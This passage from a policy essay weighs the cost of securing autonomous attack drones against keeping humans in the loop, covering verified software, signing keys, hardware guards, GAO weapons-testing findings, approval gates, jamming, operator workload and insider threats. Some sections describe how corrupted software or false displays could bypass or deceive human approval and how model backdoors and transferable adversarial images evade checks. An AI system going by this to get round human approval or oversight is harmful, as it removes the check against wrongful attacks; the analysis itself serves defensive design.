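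Proofs about trained software are possible when its inputs have a clear meaning. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied small neural networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. These networks took in a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, so the researchers could write rules for the networks and check them for every input in a given range. One rule was that the network should advise a sharp right turn if another aircraft was close and approaching from the left.

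Researchers can sometimes prove that slightly brightening or darkening the pixels in an image will not change the label a classifier assigns to it. This gives some protection against faint digital tampering, but mud on a truck or a camouflage net over it changes the image far more than such proofs cover.

HACMS avoided the problem by treating the camera as untrustworthy. A hacked camera could at worst send false data to the mission software, which checked the data before using it. On an autonomous weapon, the software that analyses the camera's picture also identifies the target, so a false label can cause a wrong attack. A verified kernel could stop corrupted recognition software from changing the drone's route or bypassing an approval gate, but it could not correct a false label or reveal a backdoor in the model.

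### Updates, keys and batches

Digital signatures protect a fleet's updates only if intruders can't get a malicious update signed. Makers can reduce this risk by keeping the signing key on a computer with no network connection and requiring two people to use it. They can also send an update to 100 drones out of 10,000 first and watch those for a few days. That would catch an update that makes drones crash, but not one designed to wait for a particular date or signal.

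To fix a flaw, a maker has to know which drones contain the faulty code. Sugg recommends a "software bill of materials", a list of all the components in a program. No binding US rule requires such lists for drones, and smaller makers often lack the money and staff to produce them.

Giving each drone its own secret key is an easy way to limit damage, because an enemy who extracts the key from a wreck gains access to only that drone and can't use a shared key to forge orders to the rest. Replacing keys can cause other problems. Panter and Falcone (2022) explain in *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships* that when a new key fails to load on an uncrewed ship, somebody has to fix the problem remotely. They also warn that an enemy could capture a broken-down vessel and use it to enter the fleet's network. Keys are easier to manage on small drones, because a crew can load one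 by cable just before launch and the drone may need it for less than an hour.

Giving each batch separate software is harder. A maker can automatically rearrange a program's layout in memory, so that an attack designed for one batch fails on another. This costs little, but all the batches keep the same logic errors. Programs written by different people may also share errors. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

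Recognition models have a similar problem. Szegedy and colleagues found in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) that pictures altered to fool one network often fooled others, even some trained on different pictures. An army that divides its fleet into 20 batches should therefore expect them to fail together more often than independent batches would.

### Limits and hardware guards

An army can also accept that software will sometimes fail, and therefore restrict what a faulty drone can do. It might allow a drone to attack only inside a box 5 kilometres wide. But if the drone uses satellite signals to find the edges of the box, a false signal that shifts its calculated position by 10 kilometres will shift the real attack area by the same distance. A time limit is more robust, because the drone can carry its own clock, and a small drone's battery will soon run out anyway.

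A drone that lands without exploding can remain dangerous, so designers can add a mechanism that disables the warhead. A 1996 international protocol requires that, of the anti-personnel mines armies scatter from aircraft or artillery, no more than 10 percent fail to self-destruct within 30 days and no more than 1 in 1,000 still work after 120 days. A timer in a drone's warhead could serve the same purpose. Disabling drones by radio is riskier, because an enemy who learned to imitate the command could switch off the whole fleet.

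These limits do little good if they depend on the software that has failed. Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026), in *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms*, propose a simple analogue circuit board between each drone's computer and its motors. Separate circuits on the board detect excessive thrust, dangerous tilt, nearby obstacles and overheating, and any one of them can limit or stop the motors. The circuits are hardwired, so an intruder who controls the drone's software can't change them.

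Such a guard is trustworthy because it is simple, but that simplicity also limits what it can prevent. It can measure tilt but can't recognise a friendly truck. A similar guard on a warhead could keep it unarmed for the first five minutes of flight, which would protect the launch crew but not troops further forward. One of the proposed circuits also lands the drone or shuts it down when a radio tone disappears. An enemy could ground every drone in range by jamming the tone.

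*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) also suggests a programmable chip that would block certain actions until a person approved them. The chip is still a concept, with no prototype or measurements. Because engineers can reprogram it, an army would have to protect it from tampering as well.

### What American weapons testers found

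The HACMS helicopter shows what skilled engineers can achieve, but most weapons are not secured as carefully. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined how well the Pentagon protected the weapons it was developing, on which it planned to spend $1.66 trillion. Nearly all the major weapons that Pentagon testers examined between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that an enemy could have used to disrupt their missions.

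Two testers got into one weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team could see the operators' screens in real time and manipulate the system. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

Many of the weaknesses came from lapses in basic security, not from the difficulty of proving software correct. Testers guessed one administrator's password in nine seconds. They found others on the internet because nobody had changed the commercial software's default passwords. In one programme, staff had fixed only 1 of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Officials in another programme said they were supposed to install software fixes within 21 days, but fully testing a fix could take months.

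Human operators did not reliably notice the attacks. One team worked undetected inside a system for several weeks. Another team forced a system to restart, but the operators suspected nothing because it often crashed. A third system had an intrusion alarm that was always red, so its operators had learned to ignore it.

GAO looked at weapons still in development, so makers may have fixed some of the flaws before delivery. But testers probably missed many others, because one team had only 41 hours and the tests did not cover counterfeit parts.

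GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) suggests that the Pentagon has become less careful about checking the cybersecurity of its weapons. Fewer major programmes than in the previous year assessed their cybersecurity before key stages of development. Most rapid prototyping programmes had neither completed the recommended assessments nor planned to do so before moving to the next stage. The B-52 bomber's radar replacement programme plans to run two important cybersecurity tests after production begins. The figures count assessments rather than successful break-ins, so they can't show whether the weapons have become easier to hack.

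The Pentagon also has fewer people to check weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the civilian posts in its weapons-testing office from 126 to 30, expecting the reorganisation to save $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office then removed 90 of 173 programmes from its oversight list, some because they had merged or ended. The cuts left gaps in the office's expertise, including in electronic warfare.

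The premise about cost is therefore too strong. Armies could remove many flaws at an acceptable cost but often don't, so neglect may affect the security of a real fleet as much as the limits of mathematics do.

### Nuclear weapons and the "always/never" requirement

Armed forces take far more care when they consider a failure intolerable. The political scientist Peter Feaver describes two demands on American nuclear weapons in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his study of civilian control over them. The weapons must always work when the rightful authority orders their use and never work otherwise. These demands conflict because a lock that stops a rogue officer also gives an enemy a way to prevent a legitimate launch, by killing the people who have the code or cutting their communications.

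Coded locks, called permissive action links, help meet the "never" demand. President John F. Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. The lock blocks a weapon's arming system until somebody enters the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. A thief who gets ten attempts at a six-digit code has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it.

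Commanders have sometimes put being able to fire ahead of preventing unauthorized use. The US Navy kept code locks off its missile submarines throughout the Cold War because a submarine might be unable to receive a code after an attack. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to all zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force later disputed this. Commanders in a drone war would need their weapons every day, so they would also be tempted to make the locks easy to open.

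No army could guard and inspect each drone as it would a nuclear warhead. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile and keeps them under armed guard. By Zelensky's figure, Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year, or 3,700 in a little over three hours. Soldiers store them in basements and trenches, and many fall into enemy hands.

The lock itself could be cheap, since banks issue billions of payment cards, each with a chip that holds a secret key and resists copying. Managing the codes is harder, because the right crew has to receive the right code on time, possibly while communications are being jammed.

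But an army can also accept more failures from drones. If a lock wrongly disables 1 drone in 100, an army that launches 10,000 loses 100 of them and can continue its attack. If a lock fails to stop one drone, that drone may kill people, but it can't destroy a city. For drones, the "always/never" requirement applies mainly to the fleet as a whole. The army needs most of its drones to work on any given day, and it must prevent large numbers from attacking the wrong targets together. Separate keys and batches may meet that need better than an expensive lock on each drone.

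### How AI changed the balance in 2026

AI has made it much easier to find software flaws, but people have not kept up with fixing them. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 that had been sent to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, November 2026). Only about 4 percent of the total had a recorded fix.

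The ledger covers software in general rather than drones. Still, many drones use widely available software, and an enemy with a capable AI model can search it for flaws. The defender then has to write and test a fix and install it on every affected drone, while the enemy may need only one unfixed flaw.

AI can also help defenders by writing proofs. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), Axiom Math announced that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of a mathematical proof about 15,000 pages long in 24 days. The same ability could make verified software much cheaper. If the cost fell from $400 to $40 per line, verifying 87,000 lines, the size of the Little Bird's original mission software, would cost about $3.5 million instead of $35 million.

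A computer checks each step of such a proof, so an army would not have to trust the AI that wrote it. The army would still need people to describe correctly what the software should do. Axiom's agents had an easier starting point because mathematicians had already agreed on what the theorem meant.

Pentagon rules in force since 8 September 2026 encourage developers to use AI but treat the code it writes as unverified. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security (Harper 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). This is a sensible precaution, but it means the number of qualified reviewers will limit how fast the Pentagon can use AI to fix the software in its weapons.

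A weakness in cryptography could undermine several defences at once, because signed updates, separate keys and coded approvals all depend on cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

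Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency considers the discovery valid and says it concerns algorithms now in use.

Nobody has said publicly whether any armed drones use the affected algorithms. If a fleet does, giving each drone a separate key may not protect it, because all the keys depend on the same mathematics. Repairs could also be difficult, because if an enemy can forge the signatures on updates, a drone can't reliably tell a genuine repair from a malicious one. The owner would have to replace the algorithm before the enemy learned how to exploit it, or update each drone by hand.

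Evidence from 2026 suggests that attackers have the advantage against weapons that are hard to update, because the weapons' flaws remain while the tools for finding them improve. The danger is greater for missiles and reusable drones that stay in service for ten years than for FPV drones that fly within weeks of leaving the factory. An army at war uses up its small drones quickly and can build the next ones with new software and stronger cryptography. An army that bought 100,000 autonomous drones in peacetime and stored them for a crisis would give its enemies years to find a flaw common to all the drones.

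## Whether human supervision is cheaper to protect

A drone that waits for human approval still has its own software, sensors and suppliers to protect, so comparing the cost of protecting a human with the cost of protecting an autonomous machine can be misleading. The fair comparison is between a drone with a supervisor and the same drone without one.

### What each fleet has to protect

| An enemy could attack | With a supervisor | Without a supervisor |
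|---|---|---|
| The drone's software | Yes | Yes |
| The recognition model | Yes, unless a person finds every target | Yes |
| The sensors | Yes | Yes |
| Stored orders, such as the area and class of target | Yes, though a person may notice a false order | Yes |
| The link | Yes | No |
| The control station | Yes | No |
| The display | Yes | No |
| The operator | Yes | No |
| The approval gate | Yes | No |

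Supervision usually adds five items to the list and removes none, but it changes how much harm the other items can do. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish test in which a drone chose and struck a target by itself. People had drawn the map that limited where it could attack, and a pilot was ready to take over. Anyone who altered the map before launch could have moved the attack, and without the pilot, nobody could have corrected it.

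Supervision can reduce the total cost if it lets an army protect something else less thoroughly. For example, an army might test its recognition model for a week instead of a year because officers will reject most of the false labels. This is safe only if corrupted software can't attack without an officer's approval.

### Keeping the approval gate separate

In the simplest design, the drone's main program checks for an officer's approval before the drone attacks. Anyone who can alter the program can delete the check, so the army has to secure the program as thoroughly as if there were no officer, and pay for the officer as well.

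A separate circuit between the drone's computer and its detonator would be safer. It would hold its own key and arm the warhead only after receiving a valid approval. Corrupted software could still fly the drone anywhere, but it could not set off the warhead.

The separation has to include everything the gate relies on. If the gate accepts updates from the same server as the main program, one intrusion can corrupt both. If the server that supplies the target list also holds the approval keys, an intruder can add false targets and approve them without an operator. Each approval should also work for only one drone and expire quickly, or an enemy could record and resend it.

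Even a separate gate limits only how many drones attack, not where they go. Corrupted software could show an officer a tank, obtain approval and then steer the drone into an ambulance. To prevent that, the gate would need its own sensors and software to interpret their data, which the army would also have to protect.

### How many wrong attacks a gate allows

Suppose an enemy corrupts the target list of a fleet of 10,000 drones so that every target on it is wrong. The fleet has 200 operators, and each approves one attack a minute. If they approve everything for five minutes before somebody notices the problem, at most 1,000 wrong attacks occur (200 × 5). If the corrupted software can bypass the approval step, all 10,000 drones may attack, whatever the operators do.

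The result depends heavily on how soon somebody notices. After 30 minutes the operators would have approved 6,000 wrong attacks, and after 50 minutes no drones would be left to hold back.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that gives some idea of whether five minutes is realistic. Twelve people, most of them officers or cadets, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. When a drone needed help and its operator did not realise it, the drone waited 264 seconds on average. Once operators turned to a problem, they took another 81.5 seconds on average to deal with it. The two delays add up to about five and three-quarter minutes, which would mean about 1,150 wrong attacks in the example.

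The delays varied widely, and 12 people are too few for a reliable estimate. The operators also overlooked fairly visible problems, such as a drone still circling because nobody had told it to fire. A false target list could be harder to spot, since every drone would appear to be working normally. But an operator who saw a friendly truck on the screen might raise the alarm within seconds.

One approval a minute may also be too fast. Cummings and Mitchell cite research showing that operators perform much worse when they are busy more than 70 percent of the time. If each approval took 81.5 seconds of attention, an operator could give one about every 116 seconds without exceeding that limit. The 200 operators would then approve about 515 wrong attacks in five minutes instead of 1,000, but a genuine attack by the whole fleet would take 97 minutes instead of 50.

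An army could slow its attacks without operators by launching the drones in waves. Operators add a chance to see each target before the attack, so supervision is worth its extra cost only if they have time to look at the target and a reliable picture of it.

### What the link has to carry

An approval can fit in 256 bits, which is enough for a drone's number, a time limit and a code that proves who sent it. If an operator's station sent one approval every second, it would send 256 bits a second. Live video might need 2 million bits a second, about 7,800 times as much.

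If both signals use the same power, each bit of the approval can have about 7,800 times the energy of a bit of video (about 39 decibels more). If the radio is designed to exploit this difference, an enemy would need about 7,800 times as much jamming power to block the approvals as to block the video. Signals in open air weaken with the square of distance, so a jammer that could block the video from 10 kilometres away would have to come within about 110 metres to block the approvals.

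The advantage is often smaller in practice because the two signals travel in opposite directions. The video goes to an antenna near the operator, while the approval goes to a drone that may be close to the enemy. If a jammer is 1 kilometre from the drone and 10 kilometres from the operator's antenna, the drone receives about 100 times as much interference as the antenna, which cancels 20 decibels of the 39-decibel advantage.

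A more basic problem is that the approval does not show the operator the target, so an army could protect it almost perfectly and still have officers approving attacks they can't see. As a compromise, the drone could send a still picture. A 20-kilobyte picture sent over ten seconds needs 16,000 bits a second, 125 times less than the video, which gives about 21 decibels of extra resistance to jamming. But the picture is ten seconds old by the time it has fully arrived, and a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour would have gone nearly 140 metres.

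The drone could also send only its position and a label such as "truck". An officer could compare the position with a map of friendly troops and refuse an attack on them. This would help prevent mass fratricide, as long as a false navigation signal hadn't made the drone report the wrong position.

### What links and guidance cost

Optical fibre avoids jamming because the drone unwinds a thin cable behind it that carries commands and video. In January 2025, Slovo's *В Украине подешевели дроны с оптоволокном* reported that a spool with its signal chip cost $500, down from as much as $2,500 two years earlier. It attributed the drop to a large Russian order that had led Chinese factories to expand production.

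Optical fibre prices rose again in early 2026. EMPR's *Ukraine Faces Optical Fiber Shortage* reports that VYRIY, a Ukrainian drone maker, saw its price rise from about $4 to $29 per kilometre in less than three months. Another maker had already paid $5 per kilometre when the Chinese factory demanded $20 more. In May a Ukrainian soldier wrote that a 50-kilometre spool cost $2,500, up from $300, in a post quoted in 404 Media's *War and data centers are driving up the cost of fiber* (2026). By November, according to Financial Times figures in Fakti.bg's *Optical-fiber cables for drones have become seven times more expensive*, fibre cost nearly $30 per kilometre, and enough for a 30-kilometre flight could cost nearly $1,000. Drone makers were competing for fibre with builders of AI data centres.

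A jam-proof fibre-optic link can also create a dependence on suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive fiber optic cable shortage* reports that in August 2025 Ukraine obtained only 72 miles of fibre from Chinese suppliers while Russia imported 328,000. The Ukrainian figure can't include everything bought through intermediaries, because Ukraine's military received 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). But the August figures show how easily China could restrict supplies to one side.

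The cable can also reveal where the operator is. Qubit's *Autonóm fegyverek a jövő hadseregében* reports that Ukrainian units have several times followed a fibre back to a Russian drone base and destroyed the base with rockets.

A Starlink satellite terminal cost about $300 in November 2026, less than a long spool of fibre. It also lets the operator work far from the fighting. In Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*, a Ukrainian drone maker says a pilot could fly a drone from a café in Kyiv. The army then spends less on protecting the operator but relies on whoever runs the satellites.

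Sputnik's *Runaway Fiber-Optic Prices Tighten Screws on Ukraine's Drone Production* (2026) reports that, on 14 November, Zelensky said Ukrainian forces had been unable to use Starshield, the military version of Starlink, for five straight days. Elon Musk replied that the US government controls Starshield and the White House decides on any restrictions. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in stressing Ukraine's difficulties. If the report is right, officials in Washington could stop a fleet that needs approvals sent over Starshield by restricting the service, with no jamming or hacking.

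Radios vary most in price. In 2025, hobby shops sold frequency-hopping control receivers for under $20, but these carry commands rather than video. Military radios that can carry video through jamming may cost thousands of dollars.

Terminal guidance can also save money on the link, because the operator needs the link only until choosing the target. Basic modules cost $50 to $100, and those that can also navigate and coordinate with other drones cost more. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon would pay about $50 million for 33,000 kits from Auterion, or roughly $1,500 each.

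The table compares these prices with the cost of a verified kernel the size of seL4, at $400 per line of code. It leaves out ground equipment, satellite subscriptions and wages.

| | Per drone | 10,000 drones | 1 million drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km of fibre at $4 per km (early 2026) | $120 | $1.2 million | $120 million |
| 30 km of fibre at $30 per km (November 2026) | $900 | $9 million | $900 million |
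| Satellite terminal (November 2026) | $300 | $3 million | $300 million |
| Basic terminal guidance module | $50–100 | $0.5–1 million | $50–100 million |
| Verified kernel | $400 or $4, depending on fleet size | $4 million | $4 million |

An army pays for a link on every drone but for a verified kernel only once, so supervision becomes more expensive relative to secure software as a fleet grows. However, a supervised fleet needs secure software too. An army pays for supervision mainly to protect against wrong labels, which a verified kernel does not prevent.

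### How many drones one person can supervise

Supervision also needs people, and even the smallest drone can require up to six to control and maintain it, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article published in The Straits Times in March 2026.

Ukrainian soldiers at the front could earn about 120,000 hryvnia a month in 2025, or nearly $3,000, so a crew of six would cost about $18,000 a month. If the crew launched ten drones a day, its wages would come to about $60 per drone. Autonomy would save only part of this, because people would still have to load, launch and repair the drones. An army short of soldiers may care more about how many people the drones require than about their wages.

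Researchers calculate how many drones one person can handle by dividing the time a drone can work unattended by the time the person needs to deal with it, then adding one. If a drone can go nine minutes without help and then needs one minute of attention, a person can handle ten (9 ÷ 1 + 1).

Cummings and Mitchell argued that this is too optimistic, because drones also wait while the operator is busy or hasn't noticed them. They added this waiting time to the time each drone needs from the operator. If a drone waits two minutes on average, the limit in the example falls from ten to four (9 ÷ 3 + 1). With the delays measured in their experiment, the limit fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped.

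The fall was smallest when the software armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Operators still overlooked problems. When the software only recommended schedule changes, some operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared earlier simulations. One person could manage one or two drones with little automation, and four or five when software suggested actions and waited for consent. The figure reached 8 to 12 only when the software could navigate alone or act unless somebody objected. In one study, operators got used to accepting the software's proposals, which were usually correct, and attacked more objects that were not targets, an example of automation bias.

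#### Swarms of more than 100 robots

Later trials reached much larger numbers. DARPA's OFFSET programme tested swarms of flying and driving robots in mock towns at American military bases. In the final trial, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one operator commanded 174 robots at once.

That operator worked with a commander, an engineer who monitored the robots, a field officer, eight or nine support staff and a visiting network engineer, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account by the team that ran the swarm. Counting everyone, there were about 13 robots per person.

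The operator also did not choose each target. To start one mission, the operator drew search areas and routes on a map and selected nine tactics, such as scanning an area from above. Software then decided which robot went where. The robots mostly scouted, because errors in estimating their positions often kept the ground vehicles from entering buildings or engaging the enemy.

The "targets" were printed markers, some of which stood for hostile people or bombs. In one run, 100 robots found about 600 markers in the first 20 minutes. A single operator who had to judge every marker would have had an average of about two seconds for each.

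Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied another OFFSET team, whose commander completed missions with 100 robots. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the study's threshold for overload. Adams told Oregon State University that one person can't drive so many vehicles, so a commander picks a "play" and adjusts it, like a quarterback. A member of a team that used 130 robots similarly said in Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* that the operator dealt with them "as a collective, not as individuals".

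DARPA's CODE programme went further towards operating unsupervised. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating dangerous operations, one commander supervised several aircraft, including in trials with no communications. In those trials, the commander could set the mission but could not have stopped a mistaken attack.

Systems used in Ukraine leave the choice of target to a person but involve far fewer drones. In a mission reported in September 2025, one operator used a scout drone to find a target, and software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer directed two bomber drones to attack it. The Cipher Brief reports that Ukrainian units have used Swarmer's system more than 100 times, with three to eight drones each time.

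| | Drones or robots | What the operator decided |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with consent for each action | 4–5 | Whether to accept each proposal |
| Swarmer in Ukraine | 3–8 | The target |
| OFFSET | 100–174 | The areas, routes and tactics |

Two Chinese claims are harder to place in this table because neither makes clear whether anyone approves individual targets. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) cites a January report on Chinese state television that one soldier could control a swarm of about 200 drones. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) describes a state company's claim of 96 drones per person. The company's engineers said the drones could finish a mission with "zero signal", in which case the person launches the drones but does not supervise them.

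The Pentagon wants similar numbers of machines under each operator. Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) quotes a Pentagon announcement from November about software that would let one person command a mixed fleet of vehicles. Such software makes supervision cheaper per drone but gives the operator less control over each attack.

There is no fixed limit on how many drones one person can supervise, because it depends on the task and the design of the display. Sudden changes in the number of drones can also matter. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people short clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and asked them to name the colour of one that disappeared. Small changes in the number of drones from one clip to the next had little effect on accuracy, but adding eight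 at once reduced it. Real software would probably report a missing drone automatically. Still, an operator who suddenly has to take over an injured colleague's drones may be less reliable just when the army most needs a human check on them.

### Bribes, threats and false displays

An enemy who can't break into a drone might instead bribe its operator, threaten the operator's relative or capture a control station with its crew. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher David Danks points out that hackers can also trick people into damaging a system. He adds that if a weapon has an off button, the enemy will try hard to press it.

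A large group of operators is more likely to contain a traitor than a small group of programmers, but one programmer may be able to do far more damage. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupt in a given year, and a corrupt operator approves 60 wrong attacks, one a minute for an hour, before anyone notices. Any of five programmers could tamper with the target list for all 10,000 drones, though an independent gate would limit the damage to 1,000 attacks, as in the earlier example.

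| Possible traitors | Average number of traitors a year | Wrong attacks by each | Average wrong attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 operators | 0.2 | 60 | 12 |
| 5 programmers, no independent gate | 0.005 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 5 programmers, independent gate | 0.005 | 1,000 | 5 |

Without supervisors, the fleet would make an average of 50 wrong attacks a year. With supervisors and an independent gate, it would make 17 (12 + 5). But if programmers could bypass the gate, the average would rise to 62 (12 + 50), and the army would be safer without supervisors. The probabilities are invented, but the reversal does not depend on the exact figures, because supervisors add their own insider risk whether or not they can stop a programmer.

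A few programmers are also easier to guard than many operators. An army can investigate five people thoroughly and require two of them to approve every change. If they turn traitor independently, the chance that at least two of the five are corrupt in the same year is about 1 in 100,000. Requiring two operators to approve every attack would take 400 operators instead of 200, or halve the pace of attacks. Operators may also work near the front, where the enemy can capture them, while programmers can work in a guarded building. However, someone with power over every member of a small group can coerce them all together.

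A false display could deceive all 200 operators at once if they use the same program. In the OFFSET swarm, commands depended on a single piece of software that its developers called "fracture critical", because nobody could command the swarm if that software failed. They planned to spread its work among the robots. The developers could also update 50 robots in 5 to 15 minutes, and an intruder who gained the same access could alter them just as quickly.

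An army can check a suspicious display against another source, such as a reconnaissance drone from a different maker. That makes deception harder, but it requires another drone, another link and more people.

Software can also influence operators without showing them anything false. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, warn that a machine that selects the options narrows a decision before any human reviews it. An operator who sees three possible targets may never learn about a fourth that the software left out. They recommend compulsory human checkpoints and auditable decision logs. Logs could help an army catch a bribed operator, though usually only after the first wrong attacks.

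### When supervision costs less

Supervision is most likely to be worth its cost for short-range drones flying over ground where friendly and enemy vehicles mix. Ten kilometres of fibre cost about $300 at the November 2026 price, and the operator can watch live video all the way to the target. A wrong attack could kill the army's own soldiers, and no test could show that the recognition model would never choose the wrong target. If targets appear slowly enough for the operator to examine them, an independent gate could cost less than making the model equally reliable.

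The calculation is different for a drone that flies 1,000 kilometres to an oil depot, because the depot doesn't move and people have time to choose it and check its coordinates before launch. Supervising the drone in flight would require a satellite link or a chain of radio relays, which the army would have to protect. A supervisor could notice that the drone had gone off course or that a bus had stopped beside the depot, but an army that cares little about such problems would save money by doing without a supervisor.

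Human checks are most needed in massed attacks, where they are also hardest to provide. An army that wanted to launch 10,000 drones within an hour and have a person examine every target would need about 323 operators, at one approval every 116 seconds. Their wages would come to about $1 million a month at the Ukrainian rate, which an army able to buy so many drones could probably afford. Getting trustworthy pictures to all those operators through heavy jamming would be much harder, and without the pictures their approvals would do little to prevent mistakes.

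Danks favours a human decision before launch, because an army may be unable to recall a weapon afterwards. A crew could load this approval by cable, without a satellite or any signal for an enemy to jam, so it is probably the cheapest human check to protect. One crew could approve a whole batch of drones for a particular area and a short period, but it would be approving the mission before anyone had seen the individual targets.

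## What earlier automated weapons show about lasting human control

For decades, armed forces have used weapons that pick out their own targets. Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. The history of these weapons can be used to test the prediction that security problems will keep a human in control. If the prediction is right, armed forces should have kept people in charge of automated weapons at least partly because they feared hacking or subversion.

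### How many weapons can attack by themselves

SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, covered 381 military systems. Of these, 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed, and the status of 11 was unclear. In 154 of the systems, software helped with at least one step of targeting, such as detecting a target or deciding which to attack first:

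| What the targeting software does | Systems |
|---|---|
| Advises a person, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Advises a person, but may also be able to attack alone | 31 |
| Can attack without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
| Finds targets for other weapons, since the system itself is unarmed or of unclear status | 24 |

Of the 130 armed systems with such software, 49 (38 percent) could attack without anyone approving the target. The share would be 62 percent if all the unclear cases could too. But most of the 49 defend ships, bases or vehicles against incoming missiles and shells, which is very different from searching a battlefield for trucks.

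The survey was also intentionally incomplete. SIPRI looked at 12 of the largest arms-producing countries, relied on public sources and left out most guided missiles and torpedoes because there were too many to study.

Newer catalogues are narrower. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes 28 air defence systems used by at least 60 states, and *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) covers 24 loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then dive into a target. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (Stop Killer Robots, 2022) reports that production has spread from the United States, Western Europe, South Korea and Israel to China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe. The figure of 49 is therefore probably too low for 2026, by an unknown amount.

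### Defences that fire by themselves

Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that has protected warships since 1980. Its computer checks whether an object is approaching, is on course to hit the ship, and is moving within set speed limits. If so, the gun can fire without waiting for approval. A person switches it on and can adjust the speed limits or stop it. SIPRI assumes that navies normally use such last-ditch guns this way, though little information about their rules is public.

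The US Navy's Aegis combat system, which links a warship's radar to its weapons, also has a fully automatic mode. The Navy reserves it for defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Scharre's later book, *Army of None* (2018), describes a key that a crew member must turn before the ship can fire at all. Turning it back disables the weapons in hardware, whatever the software is doing. The key resembles the separate approval gate that would protect a drone, except that one turn permits many shots.

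Israel's Iron Dome predicts where an incoming rocket will land and may recommend saving an interceptor if the rocket threatens nothing important. Crews can approve each launch or let the system fire while they supervise, depending on how urgent the threat is.

In all these systems, people kept control over when to activate the weapon and what kinds of objects it may shoot at. They gave up approval of individual targets because there was often no time for it. Britain's Rapier missile system needs six seconds from detecting a target to launching. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at a tank, have even less time. One that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fired it from at least 400 metres away. SIPRI found 17 models of these systems, all designed to work without a person approving each target.

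Automation spread widely despite the risk of error. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic or semi-automatic air defences. Defense One counted at least 30 in 2015, but included only countries whose defences could fire under human supervision without separate approval each time.

Concern about enemy interference is clearest in the case of active protection systems. The United States pioneered them but had not fielded any by 2017. According to SIPRI, the American military worried about their short reaction times, their vulnerability to countermeasures, and the danger their explosive rounds posed to civilians and friendly troops. Adding a human would not have solved these problems, because a human would have been far too slow. The Army did without the systems until anti-tank missiles became a more serious threat, then bought Israel's Trophy for its Abrams tanks in 2018. Concern about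 countermeasures was only one cause of this decades-long delay.

Trophy also shows that designers sometimes give up protection to keep human supervision. When mounted on an uncrewed vehicle, it reportedly shuts down if the vehicle loses contact with its operator, which jamming could cause.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

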